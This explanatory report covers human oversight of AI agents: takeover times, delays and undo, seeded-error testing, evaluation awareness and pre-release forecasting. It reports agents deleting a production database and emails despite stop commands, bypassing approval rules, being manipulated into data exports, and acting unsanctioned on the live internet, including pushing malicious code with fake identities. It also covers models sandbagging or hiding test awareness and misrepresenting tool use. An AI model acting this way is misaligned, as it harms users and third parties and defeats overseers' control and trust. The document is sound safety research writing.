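On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the crew discussed the cut-off switches and apparently used them. But the aircraft was already badly out of balance, so they had to keep pulling on the controls to hold it level. Judging by the flight data, the motor had power again about half a minute before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died.

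The first Lion Air crew solved the problem in flight, but they needed several rounds of nose-down movement to understand it. The Ethiopian crew apparently found the right switches, but using them didn't undo the movement that had already happened. Testing a stop control on a working system misses this difficulty, because the overseer will have to use the control in whatever state the failure has left the system.

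The NTSB concluded that Boeing hadn't adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the crews hadn't reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed, although the NTSB stressed that its report didn't analyse the pilots' actions. It made seven recommendations to the FAA:

- Have Boeing reassess the 737 MAX with every alert that could accompany a failure, and improve its design, procedures or training where needed.
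- Require the same of all other US-certified airliners.
- Notify foreign regulators of the problem.
- Develop methods for checking assumptions about how pilots respond.
- Write those methods into the FAA's rules and guidance.
- Develop design standards for systems that help pilots see which failure matters most.
- Require airliners to have such systems.

### How long people take to regain control

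Some automated cars drive themselves under certain conditions and ask the driver to take over when they reach their limits. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these handovers. It defines takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. It cites an analysis of 520 cases in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds and averages for individual cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) excludes the 19.79-second average as an outlier because no other average in the data exceeded 8.7 seconds.

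Individual drivers vary more than these averages do. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) cite a study in which takeovers without urgency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Most drivers respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer, so a time budget based on the average is too short for the slow ones.

The same reasoning applies to the shop's stop button. Suppose the employee's response times follow a lognormal distribution, which is common for times with a long upper tail, with a median of 50 seconds and a spread (σ) of 0.5. If the shop extends the cancellation window from 30 to 60 seconds, she will still be too late 36% of the time. To give her a 95% chance of stopping a payment, the shop needs a window of about 114 seconds.

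After drivers first touch the controls, they still need time to get the car under control. Liang and colleagues therefore define the time budget, counted from the car's takeover request, as the takeover time plus a buffer. The studies they compared recommend budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. On average, the takeover lasts about 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6 seconds. A shorter budget can make drivers respond faster but handle the car worse. Researchers have often used a budget of seven seconds, but one of the studies found that drivers still had a poor grasp of the traffic around them after that long.

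Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers on real roads, in cars whose drivers are supposed to supervise the whole time. In each case, the car was closing on the one ahead when the driver took over. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision (how long the cars would take to collide at their current speeds) was shorter in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. This doesn't show that the drivers made matters worse, since a closing gap keeps closing until the brakes take effect. But a record that ended when the driver took over would leave out the most dangerous moment in most of these cases.

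A time budget can be too long. If the request comes too early, the driver may see no danger and treat it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest, based on the studies they reviewed, that outcomes improve as the budget grows beyond the time a driver needs, then get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long. They don't estimate the length at which outcomes start to get worse.

The times themselves don't apply to AI agents. A driver is already in the seat and usually knows what a hazard on the road looks like. Someone supervising an agent may have to read dozens of its actions to find out what it has done.

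### When agents finish before anyone can react

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure. In 60 incidents, the failure was visible but people had no real opportunity to stop it before it took effect. The AI system had high autonomy in 54 of these 60 (90%), compared with 35% of all the incidents. High autonomy here means the system took the lead, while the user only delegated the task, approved proposals or watched.

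A coding agent working on a routine task deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS, along with every backup stored on the same volume. The deletion took about nine seconds, less time than the shop's employee needs to notice a warning. The agent had used an access token that the company obtained to manage internet domains, but the token also allowed deletions. A token limited to managing domains would have prevented the loss without anyone having to react.

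In another case, someone got a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records by phrasing the request as routine administration. The agent didn't need approval, and the log recorded the export only after the data had left. If the log was the first sign of trouble, even a faster overseer couldn't have stopped the export.

Wang and colleagues separately count 42 incidents in which someone tried to stop the system or hand over control and failed. For example, a director of alignment at Meta watched an agent start to delete her email in bulk. She understood what was happening and decided to stop it, but the stop commands she sent from her phone had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and shut the agent down, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

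These counts can't show how common such failures are, because journalists tend to report dramatic losses and rarely cover an agent that someone stopped in time. The incidents also span a decade in which systems became more autonomous and more capable, so comparing high and low autonomy partly means comparing newer and older products.

Wang and colleagues argue that a person's chance to intervene depends on both the model and how the agent is set up. The same model could delete a database in nine seconds or wait for an answer first. Companies choose the setup before release and can give an overseer more time in several ways.

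### Delays, stages and undo

The simplest way to give overseers more time is to hold an action before it takes effect. If the shop holds automatic refunds for ten minutes, an employee who needs 50 seconds to intervene has enough time to stop one. But if one refund in 200 is wrong, 199 customers with correct refunds also wait ten minutes. The delay doesn't help if no warning appears during it or if nobody is on duty. The shop could limit the delay to refunds that look unusual, but a fraudulent refund that looks ordinary would then go out immediately.

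An earlier warning also gives overseers more time to intervene. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a dry run, in which an agent simulates its plan and shows the user what would change before doing anything. But someone has to read the preview, which may be out of date by the time the agent acts.

Staged execution divides a job into parts with a pause between them. If the shop recalls a faulty heater and owes 500 refunds, the assistant could pay five and wait for the employee to check them before paying the rest. If the assistant has doubled every amount, the shop overpays five customers instead of 500. A small first stage is much less likely to expose an occasional error than one that affects every refund. If the assistant gets one refund in 100 wrong, independently of the others, the first five will all be correct about 95% of the time.

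Each pause also takes up an overseer's attention. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that constant approval requests cause fatigue and superficial consent. They recommend placing checkpoints before actions that are consequential and hard to reverse, and note that one placed after a payment comes too late. In their audit of 63 public papers and documents about agents, tool use was clear in 40, but checkpoint placement was clear in only 6 and the means of recovery in 2. Developers may have controls they haven't described in public.

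In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) estimated how many approvals such a system would require by replaying 2,158 recorded agent runs through rules that require approval before actions that are hard to reverse, including many that could send information outside. In 1,209 harmless runs, the rules would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, or about 1.6 per run. At that rate, an employee overseeing 240 tasks in a shift would get about 378 requests and have 76 seconds for each, with no breaks.

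The rules required approval before the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks where the researchers could identify that action. A simpler rule, based on whether an action reads or changes data, required it in 18 and would have required approval almost as often in the harmless runs. The replay used recordings of an older model, and nobody answered the approval requests, so it can't show whether a hurried employee would have refused or approved the 29 harmful actions.

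An agent may also get past a checkpoint. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve changes to live systems. Wang and colleagues report that Kiro took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

If an action can be undone, the overseer can intervene after it as well as before. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the person undoing the action must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. If the assistant overwrites a note in a customer's account, the shop can meet all three conditions by keeping the old version. If the assistant emails the note to another customer, the shop can't meet the third condition,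 even if it deletes its own copy of the email.

Undo can also destroy good work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added changes representing a colleague's later work, and then restored the saved original, which removed both the agent's edit and the colleague's changes. Merging the versions preserved the later work if it was in a separate paragraph, but the software left overlapping changes unresolved. A longer undo period gives the overseer more time to find a mistake, but other people may build more work on it in the meantime.

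Few published systems can undo an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, found a way to do so in only 27 of 435 works, and ways to reverse outside effects such as payments were even rarer. Backups must also be kept where the agent can't reach them, as PocketOS discovered. When an action can't be undone, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends telling the user so and offering the best alternative, such as a follow-up to an email sent by mistake.

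The shop could therefore let the assistant edit account notes freely, as long as the shop keeps the old versions, and hold unusual refunds until an employee has looked at them. Neither method is enough to protect customers' addresses, because the shop can't undo the disclosure once a stranger has read one. The shop therefore still needs to restrict the assistant to the logged-in customer's records.

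## How can human oversight be tested before release?

The shop's safeguard against wrong refunds is an employee who must approve any refund above $200. To find out whether the safeguard works, testers have to send her wrong refunds to review and count how many she stops.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares this kind of experiment with a checklist. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This is cheap, but the shop could tick every item and still pay most of the wrong refunds. An experiment measures how well oversight works, but it needs people who know how to run studies, and the result may not apply to a different job. The shop can use both, but it should start with the checklist to make sure the stop button works before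 timing how fast an employee presses it.

### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for effective oversight. An overseer must be able to change what happens, know enough to see when she should, be in control of herself (not exhausted, for example), and want to do the job properly.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) turns conditions like these into questions. The three monitoring questions are whether overseers have the right information, can detect the relevant signs, and interpret them correctly. The two intervention questions are whether overseers are able to act and whether the action is available and workable in the situation. The table applies these questions to the shop and lists time and motivation separately, although the framework includes them under other headings.

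| Condition | What the tester asks | A check at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Does the screen show the facts that would expose the error? | Propose a second refund on one order and see whether the first one appears |
| Understanding | Does the employee notice those facts and read them correctly? | Ask her to explain what is wrong with a case |
| Authority | May she stop the action, and does she know it? | See whether she rejects a $900 refund without asking a manager |
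| Means to intervene | Does the control work in the middle of a failure? | Press stop halfway through 500 refunds and count the payments that still go out |
| Time | Can she finish within the time budget? | Compare her slowest responses, not her average, with the time available |
| Motivation | Does she have a reason to look carefully? | Find out whether her bonus depends on how many cases she clears |

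Gaube and colleagues built a documentation template from their framework and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, recording who makes each decision revealed a risk that two overseers would each rely on the other to check. The shop could create the same risk by requiring two approvals for very large refunds. The template helps a team find what is missing, but it doesn't define what counts as a pass.

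Tests of human oversight can easily overlook the overseer's motivation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which specialists in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make, or to concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops explored people's experience, so they can't show which approach catches the most errors, but they suggest that a company should decide what it wants an overseer to do before testing her.

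### A model from medical devices

Medical device makers have dealt with a similar problem for years. An infusion pump can deliver exactly the dose a nurse enters and still harm the patient if the screen makes it easy to enter 10 instead of 1.0.

The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance on human factors asks device makers to identify critical tasks, in which a mistake could cause serious harm, and to watch people perform them. The test should use participants who resemble the real users, the final version of the device, and realistic conditions. Participants should get about as much training as real users will, with a gap before the test so they have time to forget some of it. Testers then ask participants about each mistake to find its cause.

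The guidance recommends testing with at least 15 people from each group of users. If a design flaw causes one user in ten to fail, a test with 15 people has a 79% chance of revealing it. But even if all 15 succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 18%. A test this size is good for finding design faults. The shop should make its own test as realistic, but it needs far more cases to estimate how many wrong refunds will get through.

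### Seeding errors among correct outputs

A *seeded error* is a known error that testers insert to see whether overseers find it. Many countries require this in airports, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). A system called Threat Image Projection adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag. If the screener spots it, the system immediately tells them the threat was fake. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

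For its own test, the shop should recruit the employees who will approve refunds, not the developers. The employees should use the real approval screen, handle the usual phone calls and review 240 cases a shift. With a stand-in for the payment service, approving a wrong refund costs nothing.

Most of the cases should be correct proposals from the assistant. For the seeded errors, the shop can reuse mistakes the assistant made in earlier tests, including wrongful refusals of customers like the widow, since invented errors may be easier to spot. People who aren't taking part should check the supposedly correct cases beforehand. Otherwise, an employee who catches a mistake nobody planted will seem to have raised a false alarm.

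For each case, testers record whether the employee tried to stop the system's action, how long she took and whether the stop took effect. They calculate the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs she rejects. They count completed interventions separately, because she may recognise a wrong refund but press the button too late. Afterwards, they review the misses with her to learn whether, for example, she never opened the payment history or misread it.

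The shop should also give the same cases to employees working without the assistant, and score the assistant's proposals as they stood before review. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this three-way comparison on websites designed to manipulate users, for example with default settings that assume consent. Supervised agents avoided more manipulation than agents alone, but they still fell for some of the tricks, and supervising narrowed people's attention and added to their mental load.

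*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. An organization would need to measure the person and the AI separately, as well as together, to know whether it had this problem.

### Why people miss rare errors

The shop also has to decide how many errors to seed, because people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in a bag or a tumour in a scan. They note that rarity alone can raise the share of missed targets from 10% to 30–40%. In one baggage-screening task, cutting the share of bags with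 a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

Signal detection theory separates two possible reasons. *Sensitivity* (d′) is how well a person can tell targets from everything else. The *criterion* (c) is how much evidence they want before they report one. If H is the share of targets they report, F is the share of false alarms, and z converts a share into its position on a standard bell curve, then

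d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Suppose an employee catches 90% of wrong refunds and rejects 10% of correct ones, so her sensitivity (d′) is 2.56 and her criterion (c) is 0. If wrong refunds become rare and her criterion rises to 0.8, she will catch 68% of wrong refunds and reject about 2% of correct ones, although her sensitivity hasn't changed. Caruso and colleagues found this pattern across the studies, with a large shift in criterion and no reliable change in sensitivity.

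Raising the criterion can be reasonable. If 100 of 10,000 refunds are wrong, the employee with the lower criterion catches 90 of them but rejects 990 correct refunds. With the higher criterion, she catches about 68 and rejects about 185 correct refunds. Telling her to be more careful may move her back towards the lower criterion. To reduce both kinds of error, the shop has to make wrong refunds easier to recognise.

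These results may not transfer fully to refunds, because reading a case isn't the same as searching an image. The average shift may also be exaggerated, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. But the direction of the shift is consistent enough that a test with errors in half the cases would probably overstate the catch rate. The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, so the test should give employees only the feedback they will get on the job.

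At a realistic error rate of 1%, a test with 60 seeded errors needs 6,000 cases, or 25 shifts of 240 cases each. Ten employees could finish them in two and a half shifts each. If the assistant made only one mistake in 10,000 cases, the same test would need 600,000 cases. The shop would then have to seed errors at a higher rate than the real one and treat the result as optimistic.

Seeding can itself make people more alert. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary trials. Participants found more of these Ts when the researchers added trials with feedback and more frequent targets. In a later experiment, participants looked for either a T or an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the added trials. The improvement seems to have come from expecting more targets, not from the feedback alone. An employee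 who often sees seeded double refunds may therefore get better at spotting only those. Her catch rate may also fall if the shop stops seeding after the test.

Seeding, or inserting known cases, has a mixed record as a remedy for missed errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven attempted remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

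People may do better simply because they know someone is watching. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which filming participants improved their detection overall, though it didn't reduce the effect of rarity. Knowing about the test also gives overseers a reason to expect errors. The shop can limit this by telling employees it will plant some cases over the next month and getting their agreement, without saying which cases or when. They will probably still be more careful than usual at first, so the last week's results are likely to be a better guide than the first week's.

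### From a catch rate to the errors that get through

Suppose the employees catch 48 of the 60 seeded errors, or 80%. To see how far chance could have moved that figure, testers can use the Wilson interval, which works better than simpler formulas for small samples. With an observed share p, n cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

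For 48 out of 60, this gives about 68% to 88%.

The calculation treats the 60 results as independent, but they won't be if some employees are more careful than others. If ten employees each see six of the errors and the correlation between results from the same person is 0.2, the 60 results provide only about as much information as 30 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 63% to 90%.

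Employees can also miss every error of one kind and still have a high average catch rate. If 12 of the 60 errors were double refunds and the employees missed only those 12, the catch rate would still be 80%. The shop should report the catch rate for each kind of error separately, even though the intervals will be wide.

A larger company's assistant might produce 10,000 outputs a day, of which 1% are wrong. If overseers catch 80% of those 100 errors, 20 still pass each day, or 7,300 a year. Allowing for the first interval, the daily number could be from 12 to 32. Reviewing every output would take about 42 employees, each handling 240 cases a shift. Raising the catch rate to 90% would reduce the errors that pass to 10 a day. Halving the assistant's error rate would do the same, unless the overseers became less alert as errors got rarer.

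The calculation should also include false alarms. If the overseers also reject 2% of the 9,900 correct outputs, they make 198 new mistakes a day to prevent 80. The review is worth having only if a missed error does at least 2.5 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection, before counting 42 salaries. Letting through a payment to a fraudster may well do that much harm, but letting through a slightly awkward sentence doesn't.

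### Clearer displays and explanations

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether a better display helps people catch more errors. They ran three studies at Microsoft, each with 12 people who worked at a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and keeps a step-by-step record for its user to check.

In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks such as working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that task ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer. Participants also found the record long and repetitive.

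The second study tested three kinds of summary. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

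For the final study, the researchers combined the best features into a redesigned display. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked it to the relevant part of the record. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Original display | Redesign |
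|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% (35 of 48) | 77.1% (37 of 48) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when missing one, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The counts in the table, which are inferred from the published averages, show that participants caught the same number of wrong answers with each display. The whole difference in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants rejected with the original display. With so few participants, chance could explain the saving in time, and the rise in confidence is only just outside what chance would produce. But higher confidence in missed errors is a bad sign for any rule that overseers should seek help when unsure.

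The green ticks may have contributed. The researchers added them by hand from the agent's own record, so a requirement got a tick even if the record wrongly listed it as met. A similar display for refunds could put a tick beside "not previously refunded" because the assistant had misread the order. The shop would do better to have ordinary software check the payment history and fill in that line.

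Explanations of an AI's advice have also had mixed effects. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, and could change their answers after seeing an AI's. The researchers had altered some of the car data so that the AI was right only half the time. The AI also showed 102 of the participants how much each feature of the car had contributed to its answer. Across both groups, participants changed an average of 1.0 correct answers to wrong ones after wrong advice, and corrected only 0.6 wrong answers.

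In the statistical model, perceiving the AI's reasoning as clearer increased harmful reliance by a net 0.17. Participants who found the reasoning clearer also thought the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and people with those attitudes followed more wrong advice. These two indirect effects added up to +0.43. The direct effect was −0.26, meaning that participants who found the reasoning clearer were less likely to be misled after controlling for their other attitudes.

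That doesn't prove that explanations made people worse. Seeing explanations raised perceived clarity only modestly, and the simple correlation between seeing them and following wrong advice was 0.105, which could easily be chance in a group of 200. Participants also described their attitudes after finishing the tasks, so some may have been justifying what they had done. Still, the experiment gives the shop no reason to expect that explanations will stop wrong refunds, so there is some reason to measure their effect before relying on them.

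Matschak and colleagues recommend several safeguards, including warning people that an explanation may be imprecise and requiring them to justify changing their minds. They also suggest having people record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, though this didn't help the physicians in the heart-sound trial. The shop can try each safeguard with half its employees and compare their catch rates and false alarms with those of the other half.

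### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that poor displays are only part of the problem, because present agent designs also damage the abilities that oversight depends on. An agent produces more plans, actions and messages than a person can follow, and repeatedly asks for approval. People get tired and start approving by habit. Because they no longer do the underlying work, they also lose the skill to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a version of this the "irony of automation" in 1983. As a machine does more of the work, its operator gets less practice for the rare moment when it fails.

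Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may make this worse if they treat approvals as evidence of good work during training. Tired overseers will approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, so the agent could learn to produce outputs that people approve, whether or not the outputs are right.

The first part of this argument has good support, since experienced people miss errors even with the evidence in front of them. The claim that oversight itself erodes their ability is plausible but less well tested. Much of the evidence comes from people who use AI to write or make decisions, or from programmers' accounts of their own experience. The experiments on programmers, physicians and teachers were too short to show what months of overseeing would do. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a potential danger.

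Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Their reply is that a search engine returns a page to read, whereas an agent asks its user to authorise actions. The second objection is that better tools would help. Mitchell and colleagues agree, but say that tools can't fix exhaustion or a mismatch between the person and the job. The Microsoft results are at least consistent with this, since a carefully designed display did not change the number of errors caught. The third objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training AI on the approvals of worn-out people could push it in the wrong direction.

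A more accurate AI weakens the case for reviewing every output, even if it still makes errors. If one output in 10,000 is wrong, overseers who catch 80% of errors and wrongly reject 2% of correct outputs will reject about 250 correct outputs for every error they stop. Reviewing outputs may still be worthwhile before an agent deletes a database, but not before it sends a routine reply.

Mitchell and colleagues want to keep human oversight and improve it through measures such as enforced breaks, rotating people between overseeing and doing the task unaided, and barring anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it. Employers could also seed errors into ordinary work and give an overseer a break or retraining when she misses one. These measures don't rely on a tired person noticing that she is tired. But tracking people this closely is workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues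 warn that employers could use the data to judge staff. Employees who are paid for catching seeded errors may also learn to recognise those instead of real errors.

The shop can test breaks and rotation the same way it tests a new screen. It could randomly assign half its employees to switch to answering customers' emails every two hours, and compare the two groups' catch rates at the end of a shift. If no arrangement produces an acceptable catch rate, the shop shouldn't count an employee's approval as a safeguard. Gaube and colleagues warn that such oversight creates an illusion of control and can leave the overseer taking the blame. The shop would instead need to limit what the assistant can do, for example by making the payment software block any second refund on the same order.

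## Do test results hold after release?

If the refund assistant gets 0.5% of test conversations wrong before release, the shop expects about the same error rate with real customers. This forecast can be wrong even if the sample is large and the grading is careful. Customers may send different messages from those in the sample, someone may update the assistant or the software it uses, and fraudsters may invent new methods. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

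### Changes in users, software and attackers

The shop built its test from old emails to staff. Once customers find that the assistant answers in seconds, even at midnight, they may ask things they would never have emailed about, such as whether a pair of boots runs small. A recall or a Christmas promotion will also bring questions that the old emails don't contain.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in successive OpenAI models on ChatGPT. For a typical kind, the rate varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. Some of the variation may come from OpenAI's updates to the models' standing instructions in the same months. Either way, a rate measured in one week can soon be out of date, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

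A new model can be better overall and still worse in one respect. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user had asked for in coding tasks, although it rarely did so. If the shop's supplier made a similar switch, the assistant might start cancelling the rest of an order when a customer had asked only to return the boots. The shop can also create a risk itself, for example by letting the assistant change delivery addresses, which gives fraudsters a route that no earlier test covered.

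Results from tests against attackers go out of date even if the product doesn't change. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a product that passed its tests in January had not been tested against it. Old attacks can also make a new model look better than it is. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's fixed set of jailbreaks came from programs instructed to break its earlier models, so those models were bound to do worse on it. To check that Astra hadn't only learned to resist familiar attackers, OpenAI took half the attacks from a program it hadn't used in training.

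### Can a model recognise a test?

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with customers. It may also behave worse because it concludes that nobody can get hurt, or deliberately underperform on a test of its abilities. OpenAI reports that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend.

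Researchers can measure test awareness by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it comes from a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this with 12 models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among each company's closed models, the newest did best, and companies have since released stronger ones.

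These scores depend on details of the method. All the models tended to treat transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, so the mix of transcripts could change which model seemed most aware. A set of questions that worked well on one model could also understate another's score by up to 0.08.

The other method is to read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, and count how often it mentions a test. In two 2025 results cited by Li and colleagues, Apollo Research found such remarks from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, and Anthropic saw them rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often these remarks appear in tests and in live use, and warns that their absence isn't evidence that a model is unaware.

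Direct questions therefore give a rough upper limit on how often a model recognises a test, provided it answers honestly, and its written remarks give a rough lower limit. The limits are far apart for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When Williams and colleagues asked it directly, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It mentioned being tested in its reasoning in only 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in alignment tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. Nobody knows how often it recognised a test, wrote nothing about it and behaved differently as a result.

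The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". The shop could leave similar clues by mistake if it gave every invented customer perfect spelling and the order number 12345.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts a forecast of its behavior less if real use triggers that suspicion equally often. For example, a real customer may open with "let's see if you can handle this", and a model that suspects a test there will also suspect one in a faithful copy of the conversation. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) therefore compares its tests with AISI staff's sessions with a coding agent. This helps separate suspicion caused by the task, which would also occur in real use, from suspicion caused by an unrealistic test environment.

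### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues test an unreleased model on real user messages instead of trying to write realistic ones. They take recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A grader measures how often each kind of misbehaviour appears in these replies, and that rate is the forecast. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model to check the forecast.

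In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Half of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate observed after release.

The replays were most useful when behaviour changed. Among kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times as common or as rare, they correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's older test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On those kinds alone, the older test was right 54% of the time and the replays 92%. But for GPT-5.4, the replays did no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one,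 which requires no testing but can never predict a change.

Williams and colleagues' largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the software in the test and the software in live use. They estimate that with identical software, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users wrote mattered less, at least between models as similar as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A release that gave users a major new ability might change their messages much more.

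Replaying conversations also can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI, which still uses red teaming to look for these rarer harms.

Outside testers usually lack a company's private logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) explores whether public conversations could replace them. Forecasts based on 100,000 conversations that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024 were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. The public-data forecasts also identified the better of two models 64% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. They are useful for spotting large differences between models, but too inaccurate to decide a close comparison.

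The shop can replay its old emails in the same way, with the assistant answering each one in place of the employee. The shop would learn how the assistant responds to the spelling, anger and confusion in real emails. It wouldn't learn how customers react to the assistant's answers, because the customers in the old emails were replying to an employee.

### Why realistic tests of agents can be dangerous

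An agent that only writes text can do little damage in a test, but one that can send payments or emails may cause the harm the testers are trying to prevent. If the testers replace the real systems with imitations, the agent may notice. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) had worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators.

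Williams and colleagues tried to make the imitations more realistic. They had another model write the responses that real software would have given, and let it consult the original session, a copy of the code, records of past responses, and live services with read-only access. A judging model then saw a real and an imitated session side by side and had to pick the real one. It picked the imitation 11.6% of the time when the imitation was made without these aids and 49.5% when it was made with them. Random guessing would give 50%.

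AISI accepted more risk in its cyber tests. Agents had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, inside a simulated network. AISI gave them open internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to see the most the models could do. Many testers worked this way.

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two, in a single run, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval.

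A human maintainer of the project recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. A member of the public who received suspicious code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were vigilant. These people acted as overseers of a test they didn't know about.

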